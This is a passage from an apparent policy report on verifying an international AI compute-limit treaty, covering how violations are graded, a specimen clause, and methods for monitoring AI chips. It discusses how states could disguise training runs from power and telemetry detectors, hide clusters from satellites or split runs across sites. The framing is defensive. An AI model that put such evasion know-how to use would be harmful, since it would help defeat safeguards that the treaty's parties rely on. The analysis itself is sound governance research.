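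Grace periods give states time to comply with provisions they cannot meet at once. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to gather and declare all large clusters. The ban on large training runs applies from the beginning, but for those four months it would cover undeclared chips, and 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents have ten days and those with more than 10,000 have another thirty. The Chemical Weapons Convention strictly limits extensions. Under its rules on the *Order of destruction* for existing stocks, a state that cannot meet an early target because of exceptional circumstances may propose a different one, but only within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and with a detailed explanation. This deadline stops states from inventing an excuse after they have missed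 the target.

General clauses against circumvention are meant to cover whatever the list misses. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (German Federal Foreign Office, 2015), the participants promised to avoid any action "inconsistent with the letter, spirit and intent" of the deal that would undermine it. Such a clause is easy to agree on because each party can imagine using it against the others. In 2017 President Trump accused Iran of violating the deal's spirit while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the nuclear limits. The MIRI draft's ban on splitting up clusters is narrower and better because it specifies a particular evasion, although the accuser must still prove the motive.

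Putting the numbers, counting rules and chip lists in technical annexes lets the parties update them without renegotiating the treaty. This suits AI well because the technology changes quickly, but some states may end up bound by numbers they never accepted.

### How earlier agreements grade violations

Article XII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, bases the response to a compliance problem on how the state reacts and how much harm the problem may cause. The treaty's Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem within a set time. If the state doesn't, the Conference of all parties may suspend some of the state's rights. If prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the treaty, the Conference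 may recommend collective measures. In cases of "particular gravity", it must inform the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

This structure has two features worth copying. A minor violation can become serious if the state ignores a request to correct it, so the treaty doesn't have to classify every act in advance. The parties can also act when damage "may result", without waiting for a disaster. Its weakness is that it is slow. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) says the measures aim to restore compliance "as soon as possible", but the Conference didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, over attacks in March 2017.

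The Iran deal was much faster on paper. Iran accepted numerical limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. A participant with an unresolved complaint could go to the UN Security Council if it "deems the issue to constitute significant non-performance", as quoted from the deal by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The operative paragraphs of the Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) don't define the phrase either. They require only that a participant state "believes" there is significant non-performance. The old sanctions then return after thirty days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and any permanent member can veto that vote.

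Leaving the phrase undefined helped the United States and its European allies, because Russia and China could not protect Iran by disputing a definition or casting a veto. But it also let the accuser decide whether a violation had occurred, and the only real penalty, the return of sanctions, was severe. Iran had said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington think tank, warned that this could discourage enforcement against some violations.

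In February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in Iran, slightly above the 130 tonnes that the nuclear deal allowed. Iran shipped some abroad, and nobody invoked the deal's dispute resolution mechanism. Britain, France and Germany invoked it in January 2020 over much larger violations, but within three weeks they agreed to extend the talks indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. Iran later invoked it too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA*, since both sides could use the vague standard. The three European states notified the Security Council in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China denied that the notification was valid. Under Resolution 2231, the deal should not be considered a precedent.

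The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is based on the assumption that most violators need help. Under UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, a party with "reservations" about another's conduct writes to the secretariat and supplies corroborating information. The secretariat sends the submission to the other party within two weeks. A party can also report its own failure to comply. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991), a working draft by legal experts, lists technical and financial assistance first, then cautions, then the suspension of rights and privileges.

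Much of the work under this procedure is about data. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* records that Armenia asked to revise the past consumption figures that serve as its baseline, and that the committee found its information insufficient in 2025. A compute treaty would produce many similar disputes about old chip inventories, and a patient committee is the right place to resolve them. The procedure is much less suited to deliberate secret training runs, because a government that wants a strategic lead, which illegal refrigerant can't provide, won't be persuaded by an offer of technical assistance.

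### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its wording is a useful contrast, although it isn't an agreement between states and doesn't limit compute. The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable. Its author worked on binding security agreements with companies for the US government.

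The promised controls are hardly more definite. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord as calling for "robust internal controls" and for models that do not access technical systems "in unintended ways", and neither phrase comes with a measure. The companies also say they are "committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company without either being wrong. According to Homeland Security News Wire, "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices, so failing to meet would be the clearest violation.

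### What the MIRI draft calls a violation

The MIRI draft uses the phrase "constitutes a violation of this Agreement" only for mistreating a whistleblower and for disclosing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation. It does not use the phrase for exceeding the training limit. Breaking any binding article is a violation whether or not the article uses that phrase, but an accused state could still ask why it appears only in the whistleblower provisions.

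No article ranks the violations. Article XII comes closest, because it permits Protective Actions, including military ones, against activities that are aimed at superintelligence and violate Article I (general purpose), IV (training), V (chip clusters), VI (chip production), VII (monitoring) or VIII (research). The list omits Article X, which contains the rules on challenge inspections, concealment from satellites and whistleblowers. Breaking a camera at a declared site therefore violates a listed article, but keeping inspectors out of a suspected secret site does not, even though the secret site is probably more dangerous. The omission may make little difference, because Article XI lets the Executive Council recommend Protective Actions after any violation, but in that case the purpose of the list is unclear.

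The draft requires governments to punish individual researchers for banned research in proportion to its severity, but it has no equivalent rule for states. It also does not specify which of the Council's possible responses should follow a particular violation.

The duty to report and halt a forbidden run has a similar gap. It sets no deadline, though a halted run may resume only with the technical body's approval. It also doesn't cover what happens to the model if the run has already finished, or guarantee that a state that reports will be better off than one that keeps quiet. Because of the draft's presumption about aims, an honest report could be taken as an admission of the worst violation in the agreement.

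The draft handles uncertainty better because it doesn't require proof of a violation. If the technical body can't get sufficient assurance that hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the state must switch the hardware off, and inspectors check that it stays off. The state temporarily loses the use of its chips, but the treaty stays in force and no illegal run can continue on them.

### Limits that change after ratification

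In the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can make thirty-day emergency changes to the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research.

Suppose India has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. India is six days into an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 2,000 H100s when the Director-General lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23, which the run has just passed. India never ratified the new limit, but it did ratify the procedure for changing the limit, and in treaty law that is normally enough to bind it. By default, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty may provide otherwise. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them.

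India's conduct before the change was lawful, because a state can breach only an obligation in force at the time. If the run continued the next day, India would be in breach, and it would remain responsible for that day even if the Council let the new limit lapse a month later. The draft has no transition rule. Adding two sentences could prevent a lot of trouble, one requiring runs in progress to pause when the limit falls, and the other stating that exceeding a temporary limit does not by itself release the other parties from their obligations.

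Other parties have less say than the United States and China, which can each veto the technical body's decisions. The draft leaves unclear whether they can do so from the first day. If they can, either could strike out an emergency limit that inconveniences it, while other parties would have to obey limits that inconvenience them. Even amendments to the agreement take effect when the Council agrees, and other parties may only submit recommendations. A state that objects can withdraw, but it must give twelve months' notice and let the coalition remove or disable its large chip clusters.

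The version on the If Anyone Builds It website spreads this power more widely. Its Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on an emergency change, then decides by a majority of those voting. If only the quorum of ten votes, six states could keep a limit in force against the wishes of the United States or China. These rules are fairer to the smaller parties but much harder for the two most important countries to accept.

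Domestic law is another obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce, as law, decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after the US ratified it. A compute limit lowered after ratification might therefore bind the United States internationally while its government had no power to impose it on a company. Congress could pass a law requiring companies to comply with whatever limit is in force, but someone would probably challenge it.

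### Precise rules and broad standards

Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because numbers prevent disputes over what qualitative language means. A company can tell whether it is obeying a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector can try to check. Such clarity matters more between rival powers than in domestic law, where courts gradually settle what words such as "reasonable" mean. Without a court, the meaning of such words could remain unsettled for as long as the treaty lasts.

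The argument for broad standards is that a party trying to evade the agreement can stay just under any numerical limit. Numerical limits also become outdated as algorithms improve, and a party that benefits from an outdated limit can block an update. A ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a number.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly enough to cover any toxic chemical that a state intends for a prohibited purpose, and it uses lists of named chemicals to decide what inspectors check. The Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons long before the parties added them to the lists in 2019. A compute treaty could likewise prohibit the pursuit of superintelligence and use FLOP thresholds to decide what to inspect. But it would be much harder to prove a forbidden purpose, because capable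 models, unlike nerve agents, have many innocent uses.

The choice between a broad standard and a precise rule should probably depend on the consequences of a violation and who decides that one has occurred. A broad standard is fairly safe if it only entitles a party to an explanation or an extra inspection, but dangerous if one government can apply it alone and then stop meeting its own obligations, as the Iran deal allowed. Negotiators should therefore define any grounds for releasing a party from the limit as precisely as they can, even though some clever violations will then fall just outside the definition.

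### A specimen clause

The following clause applies these ideas to an agreement with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

1. A party commits a serious violation if it does any of the following, or knowingly lets anyone under its jurisdiction do so:
   - (a) carry out a training run of more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP;
   - (b) keep AI chips with a total capacity above 1,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites;
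   - (c) deliberately block monitoring of a site for so long that its chips, at half their peak rate, could have performed 10^24 FLOP.
2. If monitoring fails for that long for any other reason, the party shall switch the chips off until the technical body has accounted for the gap. Refusal is a serious violation.
3. A party that learns of a run described in 1(a) shall stop it, seal the model and report both within 72 hours. If it does so before the technical body has asked about the site, the run is not a serious violation unless a public authority ordered it. If it does not, the party is treated as having allowed the run.
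4. Only a serious violation entitles another party to suspend or terminate this agreement. For any other violation, including a smaller overrun, the parties may demand correction and additional monitoring.

The figure of 1.5 × 10^24 is just above the average disagreement between the two ways of estimating a run's compute. The figure of 1,000 chips was chosen because a cluster of that size could reach the training limit in about three weeks. Governments could reasonably choose other numbers.

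In the first disputed case, a storm cuts the monitoring link to a site with 20,000 H100s for 40 hours. At half their peak rate, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The host state blames the weather, and its rival suspects that someone cut the cable. Under paragraph 2, the two states don't have to settle this at once, because the chips are turned off until the technical body knows what they did during the gap. If power records show that the storm also shut down the site, the dispute ends within days. If the storm destroyed the records, an innocent state may lose the use of 20,000 chips for months. If the state did cut the cable, it has an illegal model and loses only the use of some chips for a time, so it comes out ahead. The parties could treat a second unexplained gap within a year as a serious violation whatever the cause, but states with unreliable power grids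 would object.

The second case is the distillation example, in which a company trains a small model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher model performs another 1.7 × 10^24. The company's government knows about the work but believes that the teacher's share doesn't count, so it reports nothing. Inspectors find the records a month later. The two possible totals, 5 × 10^23 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, are too far apart for a 50% tolerance to cover the difference. If the technical annex counts the teacher, the government has committed a serious violation, because the 72 hours began when it learned of the run, not when it accepted that the teacher's share counts. This rule is harsh, but without it any state could protect itself with a convenient legal opinion. If the annex doesn't mention teachers, the clause fails and the parties must again argue about object and purpose. The best remedy is to let a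 developer ask the technical body for a binding ruling before training starts, and to make a state that didn't ask bear the risk of being wrong.

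## What monitoring can show about the use of AI chips

Even if the parties agree on every counting rule, inspectors still have to find out what the chips did. To conclude that a state has kept to a training limit, they need to establish that each declared site holds only the chips on its register, that those chips did only the declared work, and that the state has no other sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred separate proposed measures in a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Inspectors have counted and sealed sensitive equipment for decades, but most of the tools for checking what a chip computes are still designs or laboratory experiments.

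### Counting the chips at a declared site

Inspectors start with the manufacturer's sales records, the state's register and their own count at the site. They compare the entries by serial number and ask about any that don't match. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 24,000 H100s to a country whose register lists 23,400. At 50% utilisation, the missing 600 could perform 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. But the gap is only an anomaly, because the chips may have burned out or be sitting in a customs warehouse.

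Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site. This looks feasible because so few companies are involved. For example, only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Records of chips sold before the agreement are much less complete.

Counting the chips takes some work because they sit inside closed servers, often eight to a server. Inspectors can open a random sample, or verify each chip's identity using a secret key stored in its hardware. Between visits, they rely on cameras and numbered seals. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a cabinet, but not whether they removed a chip or replaced a fan.

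*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established. It also considers a newer method that estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip hasn't been moved to another continent, but not that it is still in the right building.

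### Checking the operator's account of the work

The easiest evidence to obtain of how chips were used is the operator's own log, which lists each job, the chips it used and when it started and stopped. A tamper-evident log reveals later changes, but not entries that were false when they were recorded. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting can't replace external oversight.

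A verifier can test an entry by repeating part of the work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The operator gives a separate cluster two consecutive checkpoints, along with the code and data used between them. If the cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint and reproduces the later one, the declared training almost certainly took place. Repeating 1% of a 10^24 FLOP run would take 128 H100s less than two days. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the parties would have to agree on how closely the results must match.

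Re-running a declared job can expose a false declaration, such as a training run described as scientific simulation, but it provides no evidence about jobs missing from the log. To detect missing jobs, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier use sensors such as power meters to estimate the total work the chips did, then check whether the declared jobs add up to it. This requires a good prediction of how efficiently each job should run and how much power it should draw, which they list as an open research problem.

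Another option is to record everything that enters or leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data, the gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from.

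The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it wouldn't directly prevent the training itself. It works only if inspectors also control what physically leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

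Baker and colleagues also discuss network taps between the chips. These would capture the data that chips exchange, which is much closer to direct evidence of training. But nobody has yet shown how to use this data to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job, and the strongest versions of these taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Telling training from inference

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, and an update that applies those adjustments. Three studies from 2026 look for physical traces of these extra steps.

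| Where the measurement takes place | Readings per second | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own sensors | 1 | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy |
| The power cable of one chip | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| The power supply of a facility | 2 or more | Simulated data | At least 96% of training runs detected |

The chip's own sensors are the easiest to use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 jobs and built a statistical classifier to recognise the training runs. They then alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier for five rounds. On the hardest disguised cases, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

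The operator's software reports these readings, so a government that runs the data centre could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that prevents tampering. Without it, their method is better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to one state checking another.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem with a probe that belongs to the verifier. They clamped it around the power cable of a single H200 and took five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, when the chip's power draw briefly drops because memory speed limits this step.

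The probe is legally convenient because it detects the step that defines a training run in the MIRI draft. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. Their best detector still caught at least 98% of the disguised runs. The main drawback is that inspectors would need access to the hardware and would probably have to watch over it continuously.

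A meter on the building's power supply is far less intrusive. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during each exchange, so the site's electricity use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this pattern.

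The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts as chips overheat or slow down. In simulations, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs that drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a better method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into short overlapping segments and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for a path that follows a strong oscillation from segment to segment without large jumps in frequency. Training produces such a path, unlike ordinary inference, which produces scattered noise.

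Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of hiding training from the meter, and only one kind hid training in a large share of the recordings. In small experiments, it increased the compute needed to reach the same result by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.7. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. If the increase is similar for large models, even an imperfect meter is useful, because a state that hides its training can achieve much less with the same compute. Better algorithms would eventually make up for this, though. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they could offset a doubling in about eight months.

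The meter was tested in a simulation rather than a real data centre, so the evidence for it is weaker than the figures make it look. The researchers built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. Some innocent work, including certain scientific programs and large batches of inference, has a similar rhythm. In the simulation, one job takes 90% of the power used for computing, so a forbidden run would be harder to detect at a large site shared with many other jobs.

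None of these measurements shows how many FLOP a run used or whether anyone approved it. They are most useful at a site that has declared only inference, where any training is suspicious. If the agreement only requires states to declare large runs, many sites will train models legally every day, and the verifier will have to check logs and re-run training to find out which runs had to be declared.

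### Making training difficult

The parties could set up a site so that it can do little except inference, instead of trying to detect training there. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, each group has to share an adjustment for every parameter after each step. For a model with 405 billion parameters in 16-bit format, these adjustments total 810 gigabytes. A link of 25 gigabits per second would take more than four minutes to send them, while a step normally takes seconds. Slow links would barely affect a chatbot, because an answer to a user's question is tiny by comparison.

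The bandwidth limit can't apply to every link, because a large model needs several closely connected chips even for inference, and those chips could still train smaller models. Newer training methods also exchange data less often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines bandwidth limits together with other checks on inference-only sites. According to the paper, no known demonstration is good enough to ensure that such a site could do little training, and whether a quick version is feasible is an open question.

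Security features inside the chip could in theory provide much better evidence. Many chips can already block unapproved system software from starting and produce a signed statement about the code they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But American companies design most AI chips, so China would have to trust that the chips contain no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. Older chips without suitable features might need to be replaced.

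*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to monitor a chip when neither the chip nor its server can be trusted. The method gives the chip demanding tasks and measures its speed and memory access, which both reflect how the chip is being used. These measurements could show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they are much less suitable for showing what it is doing.

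If the parties trust none of these methods, they can switch the chips off, as the MIRI draft requires. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the state also loses the income from inference.

### Searching for undeclared sites

If new chips go only to monitored sites, the verifier mainly has to find chips that a state already owned and didn't declare. Public records are of limited help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Its catalogue of large data centres gave the location of just 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. If one state had hidden 1% of those at a single site, it could exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit in under three days.

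The next step is to look for the buildings. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so satellites can be used to look for the cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with training times at 50% utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |
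| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 8 months |

Satellites are a strong safeguard for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would need decades to reach that limit. They are a weaker safeguard for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site that looks like a supermarket could reach in about three weeks.

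The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres above 10 MW comes from one open-source project. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But these results apply only to buildings that nobody tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a concealed site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

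Electricity records are another source of evidence, if the utility cooperates. Unlike offices, data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for analysts to check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000.

For smaller sites, the verifier depends mostly on people. Spies, intercepted messages, staff interviews and whistleblowers can point to a building that looks ordinary from above. According to Baker and colleagues, these methods need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are, and a site with 1,000 chips needs few staff.

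A tip or a satellite image is usually enough to justify suspicion but not to establish a violation. If the agreement allows a challenge inspection and the responsible body approves it, inspectors can search the building for chips, power lines and cooling equipment. Finding undeclared chips is enough to prove a violation. If the chips have been removed, an oversized power connection shows only what the building could have held.

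### One training run at many sites

A satellite search that would probably find one site with 10,000 H100s could easily miss ten sites with 1,000 each, which have the same total capacity. Until recently this mattered less, because chips in different cities couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Low-bandwidth training requires less data exchange because groups of chips work separately for longer and combine their results only occasionally. Koopmanschap and Barten count low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make compute limits harder to enforce, partly because it could also allow training on consumer graphics cards, which most proposals ignore.

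If a training run is split across ten sites, an agreement can be worded to count the FLOP from all of them as one run. Detecting the run is harder, because each site may look normal on its own. The verifier has to find a connection between the sites, such as a common buyer for the chips, the same engineers, or regular transfers of large files. If the sites are in several countries, each government may have too few of the records to notice the run.

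A similar problem arises when a developer spreads a training run across chips rented from several cloud companies, each of which handles too little of the run to have to report it. Rahman and Tajdari discuss an argument that regulators could detect this by combining the companies' reports. That works only if someone receives all the reports and each company can recognise training on its own chips, even when a customer describes it as something else. Telemetry is a better fit here than at a government site, because the customer doesn't control the cloud company's hardware.

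*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that chip monitoring can keep a forbidden algorithm out of the largest data centres, which are very likely to be known, even though it can't stop a state from using the algorithm in small secret ones. Being confined to small sites would limit how much a state could gain by cheating, at least while frontier models need far more compute than those sites can provide.

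### Sites that mix civilian and military work

A commercial operator may let a verifier re-run a sample of its work in secure conditions, but a defence ministry almost certainly won't. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that one cluster may serve both. Such sharing would affect every method that relies on the operator's records.

Exempting a small part of a site from monitoring is a possible compromise for military use, but only if the treaty's compute limit is high. If a data centre has 50,000 H100s and the verifier agrees not to ask about the 10% reserved for the military, those 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days, so the exemption would make the MIRI draft's limit ineffective. They would need almost 13 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

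Moving the military work to its own building is probably better. Inspectors can then examine the civilian site in full, and the parties can limit the size of the military one without going inside. For instance, a building with a power connection limited to 1 MW can't run many more than 1,000 H100s, at roughly 1 kilowatt each. Inspectors could check the connection from outside, although they would also have to rule out generators. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the parties would need to reduce the power allowance over time.

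Inspectors could also attach a power meter to detect the pattern of power use typical of training. But power data also shows how busy the site is, and a sudden rise might reveal preparations for war. A sealed device could analyse the readings and report only whether they resembled training. If a permitted military program triggered a false alarm, however, the state could clear itself only by explaining what the program was. Many governments would rather leave the accusation unanswered, and other parties would find it hard to tell whether their silence meant guilt.

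### Proving compliance without revealing the work

The same conflict exists at civilian sites in a milder form. A verifier who can see a company's code, data and model parameters has strong evidence of what the company did, but could also steal all three. Lawfare describes a possible solution in which one party proves a result without revealing the data behind it. That party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the correct code and data were used.

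For a training run, the agreed code might check that the total was below 10^24 FLOP and answer yes or no. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to do this in several steps:

1. Network taps record evidence of the work, and the operator commits to the records so that it can't change them later.
2. The verifier chooses some of the records at random.
3. A cluster with no connection to the outside world repeats the work and compares the results.
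4. Only the outcome of the comparison leaves the cluster.

The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. MIRI treats this as a tentative second option for when the technology matures. The idea also has supporters in China. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University institute, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Cryptography can do this for many small computations, but nobody has shown that it can for a frontier training run.

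Both sides also need protection, because the verifier fears that the operator will feed it false data, and the operator fears that the verifier will use the monitoring equipment to spy. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) suggests keeping the taps simple enough for people to inspect and splitting the optical signal on their outgoing cables, so that the operator gets a copy of everything the taps send out. This design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, which would be hard to produce.

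These techniques suit some rules better than others. A program can count FLOP, but checking whether code uses only approved methods takes more judgement, and the MIRI draft leaves it to human inspectors. A yes-or-no answer also covers only the recorded work. If the answer is no, the accused state loses most of its privacy, because it will have to disclose more to show that the check was mistaken.

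### What the main studies conclude and what engineers have built

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They believe each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own. For now, they expect determined states to be able to get around the three technical layers. They also consider only thousands of chips running for several months, which is too narrow a scope for some treaties. A much smaller effort could break the MIRI draft's limit.

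*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Ben Harack and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. The Oxford Martin School's summary says that verifying rules on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that verification is feasible at known sites, but their confidence rests partly on the option of shutting a site down when monitoring fails. They consider hidden sites the weakest part of the system and observe that existing proposals focus less on them than on known sites.

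The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the optimistic findings are mostly about large, known data centres and the pessimistic ones about small, hidden ones. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the three as complementary and says further testing must show which arrangements both countries could accept.

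| Method | Violation it could reveal | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories, seals and visits | Missing or undeclared chips | Established in other fields |
| Location from signal delays | Chips moved far away | New |
| Usage logs | Work outside the declaration | Available, but the operator writes them |
| Re-running samples, checkpoints | A false declaration | Pilot under construction |
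| Hashes of network traffic | A secret model leaving the site | Design only |
| Chip sensors and power probes | Training at an inference site | Laboratory tests |
| Facility power meter | Large training run at an inference site | Simulation |
| Bandwidth limits | None directly, since they hinder training | No adequate demonstration known |
| Chip security features | Unapproved code | Partly installed, not mutually trusted |
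| Satellites and electricity records | Large hidden sites | Available |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any violation that people know about | Available, success uncertain |
| Challenge inspections | Undeclared chips at a suspected site | Established in arms control |

The first field tests began in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The firm reports no results yet. According to the same article, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss re-running, sensors and cryptographic proofs.

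Lucid Computing is preparing another test in Europe, with stricter rules than companies usually set for tests of their own products. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, it promises that an independent team will try to defeat its system, using a test plan the company won't see beforehand, and that the results will be public even if the system fails. The test will use two servers with eight H100 chips each. Together they form a 16-chip cluster, the largest that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without declaring it.

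## How much error and doubt a verifier can accept

Every method of monitoring chips misses some violations and wrongly flags some compliant sites. In simulations, a meter on a building's power supply detected at least 96% of training runs. Whether that is good enough depends on how much forbidden training could be among the runs it misses, how soon inspectors would find that training by other means, and how often the meter would give false alarms. Nuclear inspectors have planned their work around numerical answers to such questions since the 1970s.

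### The IAEA's four numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. One of its planning figures is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

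Timeliness is how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. It depends partly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set detection goals of one month, three months and one year for these materials, respectively.

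Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will notice if a given amount of nuclear material is missing. The IAEA glossary defines 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has taken any. The agency usually keeps it at 5% or less, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. Inspectors can catch more cheats by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms.

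These numbers have weaker foundations than their precision suggests. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. He also finds it puzzling that the agency allows a month to detect a theft of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in ten days. He thinks even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop the state. Tight budgets and reluctant governments kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

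### Equivalents for compute

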